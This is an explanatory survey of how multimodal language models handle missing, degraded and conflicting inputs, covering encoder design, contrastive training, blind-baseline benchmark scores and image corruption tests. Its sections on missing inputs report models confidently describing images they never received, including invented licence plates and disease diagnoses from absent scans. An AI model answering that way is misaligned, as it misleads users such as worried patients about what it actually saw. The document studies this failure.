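# Robustness of multimodal language models to missing, degraded and conflicting inputs

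## How a multimodal language model combines text, images and sound

A multimodal language model accepts images, video or sound together with text, and answers in text. Each kind of input is called a modality. People use these models to ask about photographs, scanned forms, charts and recordings. A model's robustness is, roughly, how good its answers remain when its inputs are worse than its training data. For example, a photograph may fail to upload, traffic noise may drown out a recording, a document may arrive as a scan instead of as text, or a caption may contradict the picture beside it. The resulting errors depend a good deal on how the model combines the modalities.

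A multimodal language model might receive a photograph of a green tram outside a bakery, the caption "A green tram stops outside the bakery", and ten seconds of sound from the same street, in which a tram bell rings. A user asks what vehicle is outside the bakery. The photograph, caption and bell all indicate a tram, so a researcher can remove, damage or replace any one of them and still know the correct answer.

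### One photograph, one question

Most current models have three parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connector converts those vectors into ones that a language model can process alongside text, and the language model writes the answer. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design, in which developers train the encoder and the language model separately, join them with the connector, and then adapt the combined model.

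According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, for example, take the photograph as a square of 896 by 896 pixels and cut it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. SigLIP, an encoder of about 417 million parameters, produces one vector per patch. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until a grid of 16 by 16 remains. Those 256 vectors are the visual tokens (a token is the unit in which a language model takes its input, for text usually a word or part of one). Each covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so the route number on the front of the tram may end up in the same token as the windscreen, and some fine detail can be lost even from a perfect photograph.

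Encoders and language models use vectors of different lengths, in which the numbers mean different things, so the connector has to convert the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use. In LLaVA, an early open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the connector is a single matrix W, learned in training. The encoder g turns an image X into Z = g(X), and the language model receives H = W·Z. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a related model that outputs vectors instead of text and has one matrix for image vectors of 768 numbers and another for sound vectors of 1,536.

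*Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 125 models, found that some connectors only translate features for the language model, some also reduce the number of tokens, and some extract higher-level content. Other models, beginning with Flamingo, fuse the modalities inside the language model, through extra layers in which the text vectors draw on the image features. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture of these approaches in Alibaba's model family. A small network merges each 2 by 2 block of visual features into one token, and features from several depths of the encoder also enter the language model at several of its layers. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports that adding features at several layers in another model made training faster but gave no meaningful gain on benchmarks, so this part of the design may not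 matter much.

From here on the photograph is just more context. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the patch vectors sit in the language model's input like the embedding of any other token. The model writes its answer A one token at a time, given the image X and the question Q:

p(A | X, Q) = ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ | X, Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The photograph appears in every factor, but the formula does not require it to affect the probabilities. If the caption and the question already make "tram" very probable, the model can write "tram" even when the visual tokens have almost no influence. An answer is grounded when it is based on the supplied input rather than on expectation or memory. A single correct answer is not enough to show that the model's output was grounded.

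### Adding video and sound

An omni-modal model takes text, images or video, and sound together. Sound goes through much the same steps as the photograph. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that resamples a recording to 16,000 values a second, turns it into a spectrogram (a chart of the energy at each pitch over time), and passes the spectrogram to an audio encoder. Each output vector covers about 160 milliseconds, so the ten seconds of street sound become about 62 vectors. Video goes through the image encoder as a series of frames.

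The model also needs to place the bell and the tram at the same moment. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes how the older Qwen2.5-Omni does this. Every token has three position numbers, for time, height and width. Audio tokens are positioned only by time, while video tokens also have a place in the image grid. A video token's time number follows the real clock, so a bell at second four and a frame from second four get matching time numbers.

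Designers have not settled on how to order these tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni interleaves them in chunks. *OmniDrop* (2026) describes the typical scheme, in which each chunk covers a fixed window, such as two seconds, and puts the video tokens before the audio tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni's successor, described in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), dropped the fixed chunks and relied on time numbers in steps of 80 milliseconds. Qwen3.5-Omni lengthened the steps to 160 milliseconds and added timestamps written as ordinary text, because in long recordings the time numbers had grown so large and sparse that the model lost track of distant events. *ChronusOmni* (2025) also uses written timestamps. The model in *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025) places the whole visual sequence before the audio and uses position numbers to connect them.

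A shared timeline lets the model compare picture and sound but doesn't force it to. Some evidence on where in a model this comparison could take place comes from the few models without separate encoders. Gemma 4 12B multiplies each patch of 48 by 48 pixels by one matrix and passes the result directly to the language model; Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* gives lower latency and memory use as the reasons. Such a model could mix picture and sound from its first layer. Harwath and colleagues tested whether this happens by pairing the same speech recordings with different texts and pictures. The internal representation of the speech hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, much as if a separate audio encoder had produced it.

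They then ran 1,142 questions designed to require both an image and a recording. This time they processed each modality separately up to a chosen layer and then joined them. Joining them by about layer 12 left accuracy near the model's normal 40.4%, but joining them later reduced it to 25%, the level of guessing. In Inkling-Small, a second encoder-free model, accuracy fell less, from 43.8% to about 37%, and the mixing seemed to happen mostly in the marker tokens between modalities. So the early layers of these models do the work of an encoder, and later layers combine the modalities.

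It is not yet clear whether future models will need encoders. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without a visual encoder at 11 sizes. Throughout the measured range, the encoder-free models needed more computation to reach the same multimodal loss, but the difference shrank with scale. Extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that the encoder-free models would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, far fewer than the roughly 10²⁵ used to train a recent flagship model. They would need much more computation to catch up on captioning and reading text in images, the tasks that depend most on basic perception.

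### How training relates the modalities

Modality alignment means training a model to form related internal representations of the same content in different modalities. The term also refers to the resulting property. The training usually begins with matched pairs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder. Many later encoders followed the pattern of the resulting system, CLIP.

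Their method is contrastive training. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image vector to every text vector, N × N values in all. Training pushes up the N similarities that belong to true pairs and pushes down the other N² − N. Writing s(i, j) for the scaled cosine similarity of image i and text j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

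A second term does the same for each text against all the images, and the total loss is the average of the two terms. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, the loss would compare the tram photograph with its own caption and with 32,767 captions from other pictures.

The loss only requires the right caption to be closer to the image than the wrong ones are, so all the images can still lie in one region of the shared space and all the texts in another. This separation is called the modality gap. Its size alone isn't enough to determine whether a model uses its visual tokens. That requires other measures of what happens inside the layers.

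Contrastive training produces an encoder, which must still be connected to a language model. LLaVA shows the basic method. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues froze both networks and trained only the matrix W on 595,000 images. The model was asked to describe each image, and the original caption served as the correct answer. In the second stage, they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about pictures. The first stage takes little enough compute that developers can use something like it to add a modality to a finished language model, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) does for speech.

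A multimodal model benefits from an image encoder that has already been trained with language. The STEP3-VL developers compared such an encoder with DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, and concluded that prior training with language is necessary for efficiency, however much multimodal training follows.

Omni-modal training follows the same order on a larger scale. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the developers first froze the language model and trained the image and audio encoders against it separately, on image-text and audio-text pairs. They then unfroze everything and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, including 1.99 trillion of audio and 0.29 trillion of video with its own soundtrack. The model therefore first learns to connect the picture of a tram and the sound of its bell separately to the word "tram", and encounters the picture and sound together later and less often.

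Nearly all this material is built on the assumption that the inputs agree. Contrastive training and LLaVA's first stage both treat the caption as correct, so if a web page had labelled the tram a bus, training would push the model towards "bus". Curators then remove much of the disagreement that occurs naturally. *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion* (Li and Tang, 2024) lists LAION-5B, a public set of more than 5 billion image-text pairs that its makers filtered with CLIP, and a CLIP filter favours pictures that match their text. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction data from captions and lists of object positions, without receiving the images, and for the conversations Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers. That leaves little room for examples in which the right reply is that the picture doesn't show enough to answer the question.

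Contrastive training uses enormous numbers of mismatched pairs, but only to push their vectors apart. It doesn't include examples in which a language model receives a photograph with a contradictory caption, along with the reply it should give.

Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* that developers mostly train and test these models on consistent text and images. This is probably partly because the web is full of matched pairs, whereas someone usually has to make and check a contradiction with a known right answer. To get 534 usable test items, Yan and colleagues started with 2,534 machine-generated proposals for errors to insert into web pages, slides and posters, then had people review the 747 edited pages and slides that passed automatic checks.

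The word "alignment" is confusing in this literature because it has three senses, and the Qwen3.5-Omni report uses all of them. Its "encoder alignment" stage relates internal representations. The report also describes aligning audio with video by timestamp, where alignment means that the inputs match each other. Finally, it describes aligning the model's spoken output with human preferences, which is closer to the AI safety sense of making an AI's goals match human values. Only the first two senses bear on robustness to faulty inputs, and they need to be distinguished because a model needs related representations of "tram" and "bus" across modalities to detect that a caption and a photograph don't match.

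### What robustness means

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as the degree to which a model's output f(x) stays "stable or correct" when the input x is perturbed by an amount δ or comes from a different distribution than the training data. For a multimodal model, x has several parts, such as (text, image, sound), and a change can affect one part while the others still contain the answer.

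The "or" in that definition matters because an output can be stable or correct without being both. Stability means that the new output equals the old one, f(x + δ) = f(x), while correctness means that the new output is the right answer to the changed input. A model that answers "tram" to every question about a street is perfectly stable and often wrong. If the photograph, caption and sound are all removed, the right answer changes from "a tram" to something like "there is no photograph here". A model that still answers "a tram" is stable but has failed, because correctness is what matters here.

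Combining sound and video can both introduce errors and correct them. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAD*, put 800 questions to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with the sound alone, the video alone, and both together. The combination produced a wrong answer to 4.5% of the questions the model had answered correctly from each modality alone, and a right answer to 8.7% of those it had answered wrongly from each alone. A measure that counts only changed answers would score both outcomes as instability, though people build omni-modal models to achieve the second. The percentages come from different groups of questions and one fairly small model, so the difference between them does not measure a net benefit. They do show that a stability score needs to be read with a correctness score. Researchers often report only one of the two, which is one reason robustness testing remains fragmented.

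### Four conditions

| Condition | What happens to the street example | A good answer to "What vehicle is outside the bakery?" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The question refers to a photograph, but no photograph, caption or sound comes with it | That there is no photograph to go by |
| Degraded input | Blur, noise or heavy compression damages the photograph, or an attacker alters its pixels | "A tram" while the evidence survives, and an admission of doubt once it doesn't |
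| Same content in another form | The caption arrives as an image of printed words, or the user speaks the question instead of typing it | "A tram", exactly as before |
| Conflicting inputs | The caption reads "A bus stops outside the bakery" above the unchanged photograph | What the photograph shows, if the user asked about the photograph, preferably with a mention of the contradiction |

Degradation comes in two kinds. Corruption is accidental damage, such as rain on a camera lens. An adversarial perturbation is a small change made deliberately to cause the model to fail, and it may be invisible to people.

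The third condition tests cross-modal consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer when the same content arrives in a different modality. For example, *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave 13 models the same passage as text, as an image of that text, or as both. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit, 2026) asked models the same emergency questions in writing and in speech.

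Conflict is the hardest of the four to define. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) counts any inconsistency between the information in the image and in the text as a conflict. It sorts conflicts into those about objects (the text mentions a bus but the image shows a tram), attributes (the text says the tram is red but it is green) and relationships (the text puts the tram behind the bakery but it is in front). For judging answers, it is more useful to define a modality conflict more narrowly, as two inputs supporting different answers to the same question. Under this definition, a caption that gets the tram's colour wrong creates no conflict when a user asks what kind of vehicle it is. Inputs can also conflict with parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can answer from training alone. If every tram in a famous city is red, a photograph of a green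 one there conflicts with what the model has learned.

The conditions are sometimes hard to tell apart. A photograph too dark to show anything is effectively missing, but Gemma 3 would still receive its 256 visual tokens, with no gap in the input to indicate that the image is missing. Silence on the sound track is similarly ambiguous because it could mean that the microphone failed or that the street was quiet.

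## Missing inputs: answers about images that were never supplied

An input is missing when a question refers to it but the model never received it, perhaps because one program dropped an image while passing a request to another. The model still receives the text, which usually reads as if the image were there.

Suppose someone asks a model what vehicle is outside the bakery, but no photograph arrives. The model can say that the photograph is missing. It can also say this and then guess that the vehicle is probably a bus. Or it can describe a blue bus with its doors open, as if it had seen the photograph. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues call this last response a mirage, meaning an answer that describes absent visual input without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption.

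A mirage differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it has, such as a dog that isn't in a street photograph. In a mirage, the model describes an image it never received. The answer may still be right, for example if it mentions a bus outside a bakery and there happens to be one. But it falsely implies that the model saw an image, and someone who reads only the answer can't detect this. Nearly all the research concerns images, though a silenced sound track or a blacked-out video raises the same problem.

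### How often models describe absent images

To measure this, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about pictures, with no pictures attached. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent each question as plain text through the models' APIs, with no other instructions. GPT-5 then classified each response by whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither.

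The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described images they had not been given more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and said there were 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both gave anatomical details to support their answers.

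The mirage rate depends heavily on the surrounding text. Evaluators often add an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", because it improves scores when the images are present. With that instruction, most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100%. A line giving the number of attachments as one also raised the rates sharply. The developers' own chat applications produced fewer mirages, probably because of extra safeguards, but the attachment line brought their rates up to similar levels. Both additions imply that there is an image, so part of the increase comes from the model accepting a false statement in its prompt. The same can happen in real use, since software can add an attachment line automatically even when the upload has failed.

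The measurement is fairly coarse. With ten questions per category, one response moves a category's rate by ten percentage points. The judge also checked only for uncertainty or a mention of the missing image, so a bare "Yes" would count as a mirage even though it doesn't describe an image.

In medicine, models' descriptions of missing images tended to include disease. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, heart traces, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test used only one model and one prompt,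 and asking for a diagnosis probably encourages the model to find something wrong. However, a worried patient would write roughly the same prompt about a photograph of a mole, even if the photograph had failed to upload.

### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Call the image V, the question Q and the answer A. A model that uses the image can reduce its average loss to H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both image and question are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q). The difference is

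H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording of a question already makes "tram" 90% likely and "bus" 10%, and the photograph always settles the matter, ignoring the photograph costs about 0.47 bits per answer. If the wording makes "tram" 99% likely, the cost falls to about 0.08 bits. Training therefore gives only a weak reason to use the image when the question is predictable.

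The second part of their argument concerns the missing case itself. Ordinary training examples pair a question about an image with the image it is about, so the loss contains no term for the same question with nothing attached. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that the question makes likely:

p(a | q, no image) ≈ ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the distribution of images that went with similar questions in the training data. People tend to take and keep pictures that show something noteworthy, which would explain the bias towards disease. This account fits the observed behaviour, but it is still a hypothesis about what happens inside the model. The big developers also don't publish enough about their training data to confirm that it contains no examples with missing images. Ahmed and colleagues did find that training on blank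 and mismatched images, with a refusal as the correct answer, sharply reduces mirages.

### Blank images, wrong images and newer models

Several models in the Stanford study already have successors. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including some newer ones, in a slightly different setup that paired each question in turn with its proper image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field, and a black rectangle. The models therefore always received visual tokens, even when the image held no relevant evidence.

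Miah and colleagues divide the number of mirages by all the test items, a quarter of which have the proper image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 57.3%, Kimi-K3 68.9% and GPT-5.4 72.6%. Counting only the items with blank or unrelated images, the rates are 76%, 92% and 97%. These rates may be too high, because the automatic judge again checked only for uncertainty, so an accurate description of the wrong picture could have counted as a failure.

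Ahmed and colleagues fixed this by giving their judge a caption of the image the model had actually received and accepting any response that reported or described the mismatch. Before retraining, ten models still had mirage rates between 45% and 88% on the blank and unrelated images alone, so the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the problem.

Changing the prompt helps the stronger models a lot. When Miah and colleagues asked models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, mirage rates fell to 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.1% for Kimi-K3 and 17.7% for GPT-5.4, where the maximum possible rate is 75%. Weaker models often called everything related. Phi-3.5-Vision got a low rate by calling nearly everything unrelated, which made it useless on valid images, so mirage rates need to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

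Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at handling missing information. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 93.8% on a test of whether models invent missing context, against 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. This test differs from Phantom-0, so the scores can't be compared directly.

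### Scores without images

A mirage is harder to spot when its answer is correct. To measure how often this happens, researchers use a blind baseline, which is a model's score on a multimodal test without the images. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without images. MMMU-Pro contains academic questions in 30 subjects, Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos, and the other three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine). The prompts were the same in both conditions and, for most of the benchmarks, required the model to choose an option.

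The study summarises each result with a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%. With images it scored 76.0%. Its mirage score is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or about 63%. The models' average mirage scores across the six benchmarks were 70–80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, but later models could evidently still answer many of the remaining questions without images.

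Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. That is the same as saying that every mirage score is above 50%. Their published counts for three models and three benchmarks allow a check:

| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
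| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

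Two of the nine scores, both from Gemini 3 Pro, are below 50%, so the claim about every pair doesn't hold for these counts. These counts may come from a different run than the study's main results. Gemini 3 Pro also has the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks, which is some evidence against the worry that stronger models will increasingly rely on text.

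Accuracy can also depend on whether the model is told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues repeated the blind test on these three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, this time stating that the image had been removed and telling the model to take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. Within MMMU-Pro, the model did better without this notice in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but exploits subtler patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though an image were present. One model and one wording are weak evidence for that. The added sentence also asked for a reason, and it could have changed the answers in some simpler way. Benchmark makers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by asking a model to guess, and under either explanation this procedure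 probably misses too many of them.

### The chest X-ray test

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions and answers, with the X-rays removed. On the private test set, the model beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. It also wrote explanations that resembled the benchmark's own.

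A text-only model can do this because the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. If certain findings are usually present when a question mentions them, or if the correct option tends to have a recognisable wording, 100,000 examples are plenty to learn the pattern. Keeping the test set private prevents a model from memorising its answers, but the model can still use patterns that both sets share. Qwen's original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark, since Alibaba released the model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared.

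The comparison with radiologists provides very little evidence about skill in radiology, because the small model had been trained extensively on the benchmark's patterns and the radiologists presumably hadn't. Given a new patient's X-ray and an ordinary request for a report, the model would have no basis for an answer.

### From a high score to visual understanding

People commonly treat a high score on a visual benchmark as evidence that a model understands images. Set out in full, the argument is:

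1. The model scores high on a benchmark of questions about images.
2. A model can score that high only by using the images.
3. A model that uses images to answer many varied questions correctly has some visual understanding.
4. So the model has some visual understanding.

Blind baselines refute the second premise but not the first or third. The chest X-ray model is a direct counterexample because it ranked first without images. The frontier models' results undermine the premise only partly. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images, so a score of that size does not require them, but it scored 76.0% with them. A weaker form of the argument survives, in which the evidence for visual understanding is the improvement over the blind baseline rather than the total score.

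That improvement isn't trivial. GPT-5.1 answered about 1,315 MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images and 829 without, so at least 486 must have gone from wrong to right when the images were supplied. Some of these changes could be luck, because the model's answers vary between runs. The blind test can't show how the model answers the 829 questions it got right without images once it has them, because a model that could guess "tram" from the question may still use the photograph when there is one.

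Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images. Gary Marcus went further in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, taking the study as support for the view that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe from AI until entirely new techniques appear. The blind scores can't support that view. They show that a score people relied on was poor evidence of visual ability, but the ability itself could still be weak or strong.

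### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which tries to restore the second premise by changing the benchmark. They first test every model in a comparison without images and delete each question that at least one model answered correctly. They then compare the models, now with images, on the remaining questions. Optionally, they also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and remove any others it can answer.

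B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark when applied to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models without the optional step. It kept 428 questions from MMMU-Pro, 514 from MedXpertQA-MM and 240 from MicroVQA. Many of the removed questions were probably fine, because B-Clean cannot distinguish lucky guesses from answers that the question gave away. If three models guess independently, at least one will be right 49% of the time with five options (1 − 0.8³) and 58% of the time with four. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which lowers these percentages.

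The remaining questions test image use more directly. On MMMU-Pro, the three models scored between 67% and 73%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of them had answered any of those questions correctly without the image, so this is good evidence that the images contributed. Scores were between 39% and 52% on MedXpertQA-MM, and between 15% and 23% on MicroVQA, where guessing would give about 20%. The MicroVQA result suggests that the models are weak at microscopy, but B-Clean makes them look worse than they are, because the filter preferentially keeps questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer.

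The study also reports that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, where they ended up only one or two points apart. The more interesting change is that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean has to be repeated for each new set of models and that its scores have no meaning outside that set. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Mirage Probes*. Based on probes of internal states, they hypothesise that some mirages come from patterns in the text and others from a false image represented inside the model. If so, cleaning up a benchmark's text would address only the first kind.

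### Tests on which the image matters

Other tests have produced less dramatic results. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) examined MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions chosen because they seemed to need the image. Three fairly small models had the same average accuracy with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions. But shuffling the no-image results across questions still produced matches on 17.0%, by coincidence. The excess was only 3.2 points, mostly in mathematics and science, where a model can often use knowledge in place of visual evidence. Most of the matching questions didn't give away their answers. All three models got 164 of the 303 wrong both with and without the image, and only 26 were questions that all three answered correctly without it.

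The same audit shows that a blind score partly measures willingness to answer. Without images, GPT-5-nano failed to choose a usable option on 67.5% of the questions, against 10.3% with images. For InternVL3-8B the share rose from zero to 20.5%, and for Ristretto-3B only to 1.1%. A model that always picks an option gets a higher blind score than one that correctly replies that the image is missing, so its mirage score makes the questions look easier to answer without images than a more cautious model's would.

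The size of the effect also varies widely between kinds of question. In Ahmed and colleagues' ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image, but having the image raised accuracy by 1 point in one domain and 77 in another. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points on the easiest version of the questions when the images were removed. The paper reports no sizable group of questions that the text alone could answer.

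The mirage score can understate how much a test depends on its images because the formula doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose a test gives two options per question, and a model scores 90% with the images and 50% without them. Its mirage score would be 56%, even though random guessing would also score about 50%.

Researchers have to change an image, not remove it, to find out what a model does with an image it has. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* describes an experiment that used 800 pairs of pictures that look similar but differ in meaning. After a model had reasoned about one picture, the researchers swapped in the other and tested whether the model noticed. Models from the Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL families overwhelmingly missed the change, even though such models often write that they are checking the figure again, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. The models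 may well have used the first picture properly, but once the reasoning was under way, replacing the picture often didn't change the answer.

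## Degraded inputs: accidental corruption and deliberate perturbation

Unlike a missing input, a degraded input reaches the model, but some of its evidence is damaged. The damage may be accidental corruption, as when a phone compresses the tram photograph too heavily or traffic drowns out the bell. It may also be an adversarial perturbation, which someone designs to make the model fail.

### Average damage and worst-case damage

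A corruption test measures robustness in the average case. Researchers take a set C of typical kinds of damage, apply each one to the input x, and calculate how often the model f still gives the right answer y:

average-case accuracy = mean over c in C of P[f(c(x)) = y]

An adversarial test is about the worst case. An input counts as safe only if the answer stays right for every change δ up to a permitted size ε:

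worst-case accuracy = P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. This figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might find a more harmful change.

A model can do well in the average case and badly in the worst case because harmful changes can be extremely rare. Suppose a simple model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "tram" if the total is high enough. A photograph of 896 by 896 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has about n = 2.4 million values. Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε mostly cancels out. If all the weights have the same size w, the total moves by about εw√n. An adversary who knows the weights can choose every change to push the total in the same direction, which moves it by εwn, or about 1,550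 (√n) times as far. Real networks aren't this simple, so the number is only an illustration, but the example shows why robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

Resistance to deliberate perturbation does not guarantee resistance to accidental corruption either. A model that withstands every change up to ε also withstands random changes up to ε, but most corruptions are far larger. Darkening a photograph can change nearly every pixel value by a large amount, and rotating it moves its contents to different pixels. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of test. Two models with very large encoders, trained to resist perturbation, also handled blur, noise and similar damage better than other defended models. The comparison does not show how they would compare with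 an undefended model.

### What blur, noise and distortion cost

Most corruption tests follow ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers in which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at graded strengths. In *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024), Zhang, Pang and colleagues extended this approach to more than 100 multimodal systems. Their benchmark, MMCBench, has 29 types of corruption for images, 16 for speech and 23 for text. For image captioning, they chose 1,000 difficult images from a pool of 3 million, and a random set for comparison.

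They had no list of correct answers, so they used CLIP to measure how similar the original image was to the caption a model wrote for the damaged version. The score adds up the average similarities for the 29 corruptions and multiplies by 100, so the maximum is 2,900. The best model, CogVLM, scored 857, or about 0.30 per corruption. Because of the modality gap, CLIP rarely gives even an accurate caption a similarity close to 1, so the scores are mainly useful for ranking models. A bigger language model did not reliably help. InstructBLIP scored 816 with a language model of 7 billion parameters and 796 with one of 13 billion.

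Later benchmarks mostly use questions with known answers. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, which tests 34 capabilities, such as recognising objects or reasoning about what is in a picture, under 40 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Where a corruption setting has no natural maximum, the strongest level is the most damage at which people can still recognise the image, so a wrong answer is usually due to the model rather than to missing evidence.

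Qiu and colleagues also report results for a smaller version with 50 questions per capability. Across 11 models, average accuracy fell from 65.0% on clean images to 60.1% on corrupted ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 79.7% to 73.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 78.7% to 71.9%. GPT-4o lost the most, falling from 70.5% to 62.2%, which put it just below the much older LLaVA-1.5 (66.6% to 62.7%). A model that is more accurate on clean images is therefore not always more accurate on corrupted ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were also only weakly correlated.

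The loss averaged five points but varied a lot by type of corruption. The 11 models' average score fell to 55.1% with blur and 56.2% with compression, but was 63.2% with colour changes.

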